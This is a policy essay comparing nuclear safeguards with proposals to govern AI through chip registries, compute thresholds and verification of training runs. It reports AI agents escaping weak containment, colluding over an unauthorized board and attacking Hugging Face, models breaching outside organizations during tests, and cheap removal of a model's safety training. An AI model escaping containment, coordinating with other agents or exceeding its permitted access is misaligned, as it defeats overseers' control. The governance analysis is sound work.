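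On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Earlier that month Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a firm that broke it would risk only its reputation. The joint text that seven companies signed in November added promises about testing. Firms can promise testing and auditing more easily than restraint, because they can do both while still racing their competitors.

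### Conscience, liability and reputation

A firm motivated mainly by the common good would presumably slow down as its models became more dangerous, even if nothing had gone wrong. A firm protecting itself from lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity would be more likely to stop after an incident, fix the fault and start again. The pauses of 2026 fit self-protection better, because they followed incidents that had become public or soon would, and the firms resumed, or planned to resume, once they trusted their own safeguards.

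The legal threat was growing at the time. Common Dreams describes a Senate bill that would make developers of the most powerful models liable for failing to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe releases. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, shut down firms that violated the ban and send individual developers to prison for up to 20 years. Congress was unlikely to consider such laws before January 2027, so only the prospect of them could have influenced the firms.

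A safety failure damages a firm's reputation only if someone finds out about it. Askell and colleagues expect companies that deal repeatedly with customers and regulators to take safety more seriously, but they also cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is not straightforward. In July the victim, Hugging Face, raised the alarm, but an incident confined to a firm's own computers might never have come to light. Mandatory incident reporting would therefore strengthen firms' existing motive to protect their reputations by taking safety seriously.

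Self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees of AI firms generally worry more. People with such beliefs have a personal reason to slow down, and some influence over what their employers do. But Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned, argued that even worried developers keep going because they expect their competitors to.

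For an agency, the type of danger matters more than the uncertainty about firms' motives. Whatever their motives, firms may respond well to an incident that embarrasses them and leaves time for repairs. Extinction would leave no chance for repairs, and the risk might rise gradually without causing an embarrassing incident first.

### Other ways to read the record

Talk of an AI race may help to cause one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) among the works that warn of this effect. It could happen in the assurance game with a 50% risk of disaster, where a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If officials on both sides keep hearing that the other will never stop, their confidence can fall below that level, and both states will race even though both would have preferred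 mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing the language would not affect the outcome, because racing is each state's best choice whatever it expects its rival to do.

In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han told all participants that they were racing for supremacy. A second group with the same payoffs but neutral instructions would have shown how much this wording affected their behavior. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to make cooperation easier. An agency could correct some of these by publishing evidence when firms or states do hold back.

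Critics of a coordinated slowdown also worry that it would protect the leading companies. If the leaders agree not to advance, they can keep their customers and avoid the cost of competing, while newcomers must pay for the same audits with less revenue. Most signatories of the White House accord are among the largest companies in the industry. Meta's scepticism about a slowdown also fits this account, since a firm trying to catch up has more to lose from a freeze.

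Fudenberg and Koh's model only partly answers the concern that firms would use safety as an excuse to collude. Its firms prefer to race when there is no danger, but racing costs them nothing. Real firms spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, and could profit from an agreement to spend less even if their AI systems were perfectly safe. Competition authorities would therefore have good reason to examine any private agreement on the speed of development.

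Some protection for the leading firms might even improve safety. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. But protection would also reduce competition and give a few firms more power. An agency could limit these effects by applying its strictest rules only to models above a high capability threshold, which would exempt most newcomers, and by letting governments rather than the leading firms set the threshold.

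On a third reading, the incidents are engineering failures that better engineering can fix. This fits the views of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Part of the record supports this reading. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

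The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as the result of a faulty setup, because weak containment let the AI agents out but does not explain why so many joined in. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

If the engineering reading is right, an agency should concentrate on containment standards and incident reports, and limiting the speed of development would bring few benefits relative to its drawbacks. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same attack. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, and that safety work would not keep up unless capabilities advanced more slowly. On both views, containment should improve immediately,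 but they differ over whether engineers can fix each fault before the next generation of models makes it more dangerous.

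## Choose what to control: nuclear material compared with chips, models and methods

An agency needs something its inspectors can count and its members can withhold, whether it limits the speed of AI development or only enforces containment standards. Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is specialized chips, but they are an imperfect substitute, partly because developers keep learning to do more with fewer of them.

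### Why nuclear control rests on fissile material

Fissile material consists of the uranium and plutonium isotopes that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) explains that no nuclear weapon works without it. It is also hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium typically contains 90% or more. Enrichment means separating nearly identical isotopes, and *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists) describes it as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium normally comes from reprocessing, which separates it from uranium that has been in a reactor.

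Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that both materials have unique, measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can detect even tiny traces. Inspectors can also keep accounts of the material under safeguards, so missing material is a warning sign. Under the IAEA's rules, safeguards on a batch can end once the agency determines that the state has consumed it, diluted it beyond any relevant nuclear use or made it practically irrecoverable.

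Finally, a bomb takes a roughly fixed amount of nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that these figures are not the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. That would make the plutonium figure about 1 kg. The cost of inspections makes the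 dispute political, because halving the plutonium figure would, Moore notes, require inspections about twice as often. But the dispute is over where to set a fixed threshold. The uranium figures date from 1980, and nobody claims that the amount of material needed for a bomb falls every year.

### How the inputs to AI compare

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) rate the inputs to AI and the resulting trained model on four properties that make something easier to govern. The ratings are judgments, and several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI.

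| | Detectable | Possible to withhold | Measurable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Skilled people are easier to find than algorithms, but a researcher's contribution is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control where people work and what they think about. Chips are easier to control because each can run only one user's computation at a time, and whoever has the chip can deny others access to it.

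Fissile material has two properties, missing from the table, that make it easier to control than chips. One is that it is used up, whereas a chip can be used again. Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. If a laboratory carries out a forbidden training run, it still has all its chips afterwards, so counting them would not reveal the run. An agency would therefore have to check what large clusters of chips are doing as well as where they are.

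Unlike the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon, the number of chips needed for a given AI capability is also not fixed. It falls as methods improve, and this difference could matter more than any other.

### The case for controlling chips

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. It also estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, which would give inspectors time to notice one. A state could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility.

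The supply chain for advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of these chips. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control.

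Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn accept these facts but expect them to change. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can get only from them. They regard the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States as temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Chips are harder for border guards to detect than plutonium because they are not radioactive.

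These objections are stronger against a plan to keep chips from a determined great power than against a plan to track large clusters. If China built its own supply chain, an agency could still register and inspect Chinese data centres, provided that China was a member, but it could no longer withhold chips as a penalty for violations. An agency whose authority rests on the present supply chain therefore needs to secure China's participation while other members can still offer China chips it needs.

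The agency would also have to decide where in the supply chain control begins. IAEA safeguards do not apply to uranium ore. The full procedures start when material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and states can ask for exemptions, such as for gram quantities inside measuring instruments. By analogy, an AI agency could begin with finished data-centre chips and exempt phones, laptops and small clusters. Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding consumer hardware, to protect privacy and ordinary commerce.

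### Anyone can copy a trained model

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a few dozen may be enough to run one copy. Someone who obtains the weights gets the result of the training without needing the cluster. Nuclear technology has no parallel, because enriched uranium can't be copied. Information about bomb design is easy to copy, but a state that has it still needs the fissile material.

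Anyone with a copy of a model may be able to remove the developer's safeguards. Researchers needed only $200 and a single graphics processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Klyman and Piliero (2024) conclude in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind the frontier were already free to download. There was still a gap in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than the other open models in Xiaomi's comparison. The leading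 closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

Those points do not convert directly into months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. If a leader is only that far ahead of its closest rivals, one rival could make near-frontier capability available to everyone within months by publishing its model's weights.

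An agency that controls chips therefore also needs authority over the models trained on them, including how securely developers store the weights and whether they may publish them. Without this authority, the agency would be guarding an enrichment plant but not the uranium it produces. Open release of models below the danger level benefits researchers and small firms, so the agency should restrict only models that have failed a safety test or have not been tested.

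### Civilian uses and the missing dividing line

The world loses relatively little by restricting fissile material, because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of its energy. AI, by contrast, is useful almost everywhere. Several years ago, Nvidia and Amazon estimated that 80–90% of the work on AI hardware was running existing models, so most AI chips may not be training anything. A cap on the number of chips in a country would therefore mostly restrict ordinary services. A limit on large training runs would affect far fewer people, but it is harder to check than a cap on chips.

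The civilian and military sides of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel but agree not to enrich uranium themselves. No similar bargain is available when the same model that helps chemists find drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

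The line between peaceful and military nuclear activity is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that scientists found civilian applications for the plutonium recovered by reprocessing, whereas Klyman and Piliero say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. States had to negotiate the line, as Röhrlich points out, but once they have agreed on one, inspectors can use an instrument to determine which side a sample is on, for example by distinguishing uranium enriched to 19% from uranium enriched to 21%. Inspectors can also count the calculations in an AI training run, but nothing physical happens when the count passes 10^26, and the count measures how much computation was used rather than how dangerous the model is.

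Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state has it, while AI becomes more useful gradually. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception. That exception could be what matters most to an agency concerned with existential risk, but the agency would still not know in advance how much computing power brings a developer close to superintelligence.

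In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) thinks this uncertainty has to be addressed before any question of design. He argues that nobody has established how AI could destroy the world, and that the nuclear record suggests states need to agree on a threat before they act on it together. Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation supports his argument. The attack on Hugging Face did not show how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

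Some dangerous models may not need a large training run. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, accordingly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences (10^23 operations) than for general models (10^26).

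The IAEA faced a similar problem in 1999 with neptunium and americium, which also raised proliferation concerns. Its Board judged the risk much lower than for uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA wrote to 39 states asking for annual updates instead of extending full safeguards. An AI agency could likewise rely on reporting by the developers of specialized biological models, and focus more on the laboratories that would have to turn a design into a pathogen.

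### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If better methods divide the requirement by *r* each year, after *t* years it is 10^26/*r*^*t*. The table shows what this means for an inspector after two years. The chip counts are for an assumed 90-day run on H100s working at 30% of their top speed. The power figures cover only the chip systems and use specifications from Sastry and colleagues.

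| Yearly improvement (*r*) | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 43,000 | 55 MW |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 6 MW |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.5 MW |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 430 | 0.6 MW |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | 17 | 0.02 MW |

With threefold improvement, a violator still needs a substantial data centre after two years. With tenfold improvement, 54 servers with eight chips each would be enough. The amount of plutonium required stays at 8 kg over the same two years.

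Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall at the corresponding rate, threefold annual improvement in methods would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $5 million in two years, and tenfold annual improvement would cut it to about $450,000.

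Nobody knows which row of the table is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that put algorithmic progress at about three- or fourfold a year. One of them is a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The error ranges of the published estimates run from 1.1 to 300. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a subjectively weighted average based on the cheapest model so far at each level of capability.

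The estimates vary so much mainly because the data are poor. Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers must estimate trends from a handful of models. Companies may also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A designer can reasonably plan for three- to tenfold improvement, but should not choose a system that fails if the rate is higher.

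The Epoch AI post attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including text that existing models generate. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. The threshold could therefore fall much faster for a developer with access to a frontier model than for one starting from scratch. An agency might need to ask which existing models a developer used in training, and count some of the compute used to train them.

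Other evidence suggests that improved methods help large developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern designs with those of a decade ago at different scales. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but at only 10^16 operations the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same period. This makes control easier because someone with very little computing power benefits less from other people's discoveries. However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, a millionth of what the tenfold row of the table requires, so the pattern may not hold at the scales an agency would supervise.

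The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single design change from an older type of network to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. If progress comes in such jumps, the requirement could hold steady for years and then fall sharply after one publication. An annual review of the threshold would then be too slow, and the agency would need the power to change it at short notice.

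### How long control of the largest facilities would last

Afina and Lewis conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, because AI is essentially software and difficult or impossible to contain. They acknowledge that training can require supercomputers, and the case for controlling chips is based on this requirement. Its supporters propose that an agency supervise only the largest facilities, for as long as the most dangerous models can be made only there, and do not claim that it could contain all AI.

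Sastry and colleagues defend this by distinguishing two meanings of "the danger level". If the danger always lies with the most capable models, falling compute requirements matter less, because developers use the efficiency gains to build more capable models. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and those models will still need the biggest clusters. But if the danger lies in a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, falling requirements eventually put that capability within reach of ordinary companies and then of individuals.

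The two thresholds move apart quickly. At present rates, a threshold that followed the frontier would rise from 10^26 operations to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. If methods improved threefold each year, the computation needed for the fixed capability would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 in the same period, less than a two-hundredth of the new frontier threshold. An agency that monitored only the frontier would therefore miss models with capabilities that had recently alarmed it.

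How long control lasts depends on the size of the smallest cluster the agency supervises. Suppose it supervises every cluster able to complete a run of *U* operations, and a dangerous capability currently takes *T* operations, a number that falls by a factor of *r* each year. The capability then stays inside supervised facilities for log(*T*/*U*)/log(*r*) years. If *T* is 10^26 and *U* is 10^24, this gives 4.2 years when *r* is 3, 2.6 when it is 6, 2.0 when it is 10 and 1.2 when it is 50. Lowering *U* by another factor of ten adds about two years when *r* is 3 and one year when it is 10.

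The formula assumes that nobody steals or publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Either would end the protection at once. It also assumes that violators cannot combine smaller sites, but Sastry and colleagues warn that advances in splitting a training run between data centres could make this practical.

A lower limit also means more inspections. A 90-day run of 10^24 operations takes about 430 H100s, so the agency would have to supervise many businesses that pose no threat. The number of these businesses would keep growing, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. If the agency raised the limit to keep its workload manageable, it would gain less time.

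On this point, critics and supporters are closer than they first appear. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls give the country imposing them time before others catch up, and say the policy question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues want society to use its most powerful, supervised compute to develop defences before the same capabilities spread. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a delay is worthwhile if safety research advances during it. Two to four years could be enough to develop better containment or prepare for engineered pathogens, but an agency that spent that time negotiating its own rules would waste it. Nuclear inspections took more than eight years to begin. In eight years, a threefold annual improvement in efficiency would cut a requirement of 10^26 operations to about 1.5 × 10^22.

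For this reason a treaty should not fix the threshold as a number, but could specify who may change it, on what evidence and how fast. The nuclear rules are a poor guide to making such changes. The IAEA's Board can add to the list of controlled materials, but under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition made after the agreement enters into force applies to a state only once that state accepts it. This has been tolerable for nuclear materials, whose physics does not change. In an AI agreement, it would let any member keep the old threshold even after the compute needed to build a dangerous model had fallen below it.

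## Check compliance: nuclear safeguards and their AI counterparts

A compute threshold is useful only if the agency can tell whether members respect it. The IAEA has worked on a similar problem since its first inspection in 1962. It asks each state to declare its nuclear material, compares the declaration with its own measurements, and looks for anything the state left out. Much of this method carries over to counting chips, but it is less useful for finding out what the chips are doing or how dangerous a model is.

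### From declaration to material balance

Under the standard agreement for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons, a state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must also run a national system that measures and records this material, so IAEA inspectors begin by auditing the state's records. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the state must also send preliminary design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors later check that the finished plant matches the design.

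At the end of each accounting period, the plant's operator measures everything on hand, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, its books should show 600 kg. If the operator measures only 560 kg, MUF is 40 kg.

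For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error, so a plant that handles material in bulk expects a nonzero MUF. If 40 kg of plutonium appears to be missing, an inspector has to decide whether the figure reflects ordinary error or the loss of enough plutonium for five bombs.

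### Why the accounts need backing

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the expected uncertainty of the balance at such a plant is 1% of the amount it handles. That is a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If nobody has taken any plutonium and the errors follow a bell curve, MUF will lie within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

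The IAEA usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. At 5%, the alarm in this example would sound when MUF exceeded 132 kg. The table shows how likely that is for different amounts of missing plutonium.

| Plutonium removed during the year | Chance that the accounts raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 160 kg | 64% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The accounts are almost as likely to raise an alarm when nothing is missing as when enough plutonium for a bomb is missing. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, give a similar figure for a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The plant would have to lose 246 kg of plutonium before its accounts had a 95% chance of revealing the loss. They report that the IAEA has acknowledged that accounting cannot reliably detect the loss of one "significant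 quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, and that the agency adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could achieve.

More frequent measurement would help. If the operator took stock every week, 1% of a week's plutonium would be only 1.5 kg, and the accounts could reliably detect the sudden removal of about 5 kg. This ignores errors in measuring what is already inside the plant. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that taking stock of a large plant takes about a week.

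The IAEA therefore backs the accounts with seals and cameras, which cover the periods when no inspector is present. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. More advanced seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and encrypts its data. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the contents again. Kuperman and colleagues consider seals and cameras a useful complement to better accounting but not a substitute for it, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks to watch them all.

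On their visits, inspectors examine records, count items and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also wipe surfaces with very clean cotton, and a laboratory can find particles on it a few thousandths of a millimetre across and work out what kind of uranium or plutonium they came from. Contamination could produce a false accusation, so inspectors work at least in pairs and can first take a sample from their own hands and clothes. The IAEA adopted wipe sampling as a standard tool in 1995. A paper by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's view that it dramatically improved the agency's ability to detect the secret production of weapons-usable uranium at a declared plant.

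### How quickly inspectors need to find out

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. The 2001 glossary gives these conversion times and detection goals:

| Material | Time to convert it | Goal for detecting its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
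| The same materials as unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

The goal in the first row is longer than the conversion time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center paper calls this puzzling and adds that even ten days would be too little time for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board and the Board to report to the Security Council. Limited resources and resistance from member states also make inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

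These goals apply in full only to states where the IAEA has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared material. For other states, it can accept longer detection times. The 2022 glossary describes performance targets that the agency sets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, the IAEA evaluated each declared facility separately and did not try to establish whether a state had undeclared ones. In Iraq, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, one inspector recalled that their hosts escorted them to only two or three facilities there.

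Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, according to the Arms Control Association. IAEA inspectors returned with far greater powers than ordinary safeguards had given them. They found a large undeclared nuclear programme, much of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not entered.

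Even then, Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until mid-October, when it admitted during the seventh inspection that it had done weapons research at Tuwaitha. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released much more information only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. The inspectors also depended on intelligence from governments. An IAEA account from 1992 says that national sources held what little extra information existed and gave the inspection team edited versions of it.

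More accurate accounting would not have exposed this programme, since inspectors can only account for material they know about. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that states can add to their basic one. It requires them to report on more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and exports of specialized equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples there. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes the protocol as central to a shift away from routine accounting for declared material.

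The IAEA has claimed that if inspectors had had this authority in 1991, Iraq could not have developed most of its secret activities in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible because inspectors were already visiting Tuwaitha. It is less certain that access would have been enough at Al Atheer, a separate site, because inspectors would still have had to work out what the site was for. Iraq described it as a centre for producing materials until 21 October 1991, when it admitted that the site also served the weapons programme.

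Accepting the protocol is voluntary. By about 2021, it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

The last step in modern safeguards is to evaluate the state as a whole. Analysts list the technically plausible ways that state could obtain enough nuclear material for a bomb, without judging whether it intends to, and plan inspections to cover each one. They combine the inspection results with other information the IAEA holds. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

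The agency may then inspect some declared plants less intensively. Kuperman and colleagues think this is a mistake, because it relies on great confidence that the IAEA can find every secret plant in the country. In a document on the state-level approach, the IAEA (2014) says that accounting stays "at the core" of safeguards. An AI agency would also be tempted to trade one kind of check for the other. Searches for undeclared data centres and checks on declared ones catch different violations, so success at one is a poor reason to do less of the other.

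### The AI methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centres. It groups them into methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, methods that need its permission, and methods that need special rules for the hardware. The table covers the main proposals, and its readiness ratings are rough judgments.

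| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds how many chips, and where | Could start with new chips; incomplete for those already sold |
| Declared data centres | That a site matches its owner's description | Could start once states grant access |
| Satellite and power monitoring | That a large site exists | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Checks on chip use | Which large computations the chips carried out | Mostly designs and early research |
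| Model evaluations | That a model can do something dangerous | In use, but without agreed pass marks |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | That someone knows of a hidden project | Usable where staff can speak safely |

**A chip registry** would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and every later change of owner. Chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, so the records should match the stock exactly. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, a random check of about 230 would have a 90% chance of revealing it, whether the site had 10,000 chips or 100,000. The IAEA's 2001 glossary classes 90% as a high probability of detection.

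The registry's weak point is that it would start out incomplete. Companies have already sold very large numbers of chips, and smugglers have reportedly taken some to China. Until the owners declared these chips, an inspector could show that the registry's entries were correct but not that the registry was complete, which was also the problem with nuclear safeguards in Iraq.

**Declared data centres** would correspond to declared nuclear plants. The owner would report the location, the number and type of chips, the power supply and the main customers. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, early notice would let inspectors install their equipment before the chips arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that physical inspections can often make up for monitoring technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors can count the chips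 in a building, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing just by looking at them.

**Satellites and power records** are the best way to find a large site that nobody has declared. Inspectors could look for construction, cooling equipment and new power lines without entering the country. But the site must be large enough to detect. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, a capability that takes a 55-megawatt site today would, after two years, need only as much power as a large office building. Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or streaming films.

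**Checks on what chips are used for** would fill this gap, but they are the hardest part to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a state or firm account for all its large-scale computing by showing that it went to permitted activities. The paper argues that this would be less intrusive than accounting for the electricity or the algorithms.

Measuring computation raises the same problem of scale as measuring plutonium. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 30% of their top speed, they can carry out about 1.4 × 10^28 operations in a year. An error of 1% would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough for an entire training run at a threshold of 10^26. The real error would probably be larger, because chips sit idle between jobs and some programs use them more efficiently than others. Inspectors could count chips one by one,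 as they do fuel assemblies, but they would have to estimate operations, much as they do the plutonium in a solution.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposes a way to check computations without measuring all of them:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps records of each training run that are detailed enough to show how it produced those weights.
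3. Inspectors choose some of the snapshots and ask the developer to match them to a declared run.
4. A register of chip sales ensures that nobody builds up a large stock of chips outside the system.

Random sampling could make this affordable. Suppose each chip saves one snapshot a month and inspectors examine one snapshot in a thousand. The table shows their chance of examining at least one snapshot from an undeclared three-month run.

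| Chips used in the run | Snapshots saved | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | 129,000 | Almost 100% |
| 430 | 1,290 | 72% |
| 17 | 51 | 5% |

These are the numbers of chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations today, and for the same capability after two years of tenfold or fiftyfold annual improvement. Sampling works well if the annual improvement is tenfold, but badly if it is fiftyfold. The calculation also depends on every chip saving its snapshots faithfully and on developers being unable to fabricate convincing records. Nobody has shown that either condition holds in a large working data centre.

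*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches, so that the system could still work if one fails. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people. According to the paper, developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Existing chips may lack the necessary security features, so attaching separate devices could be faster than waiting for new chips.

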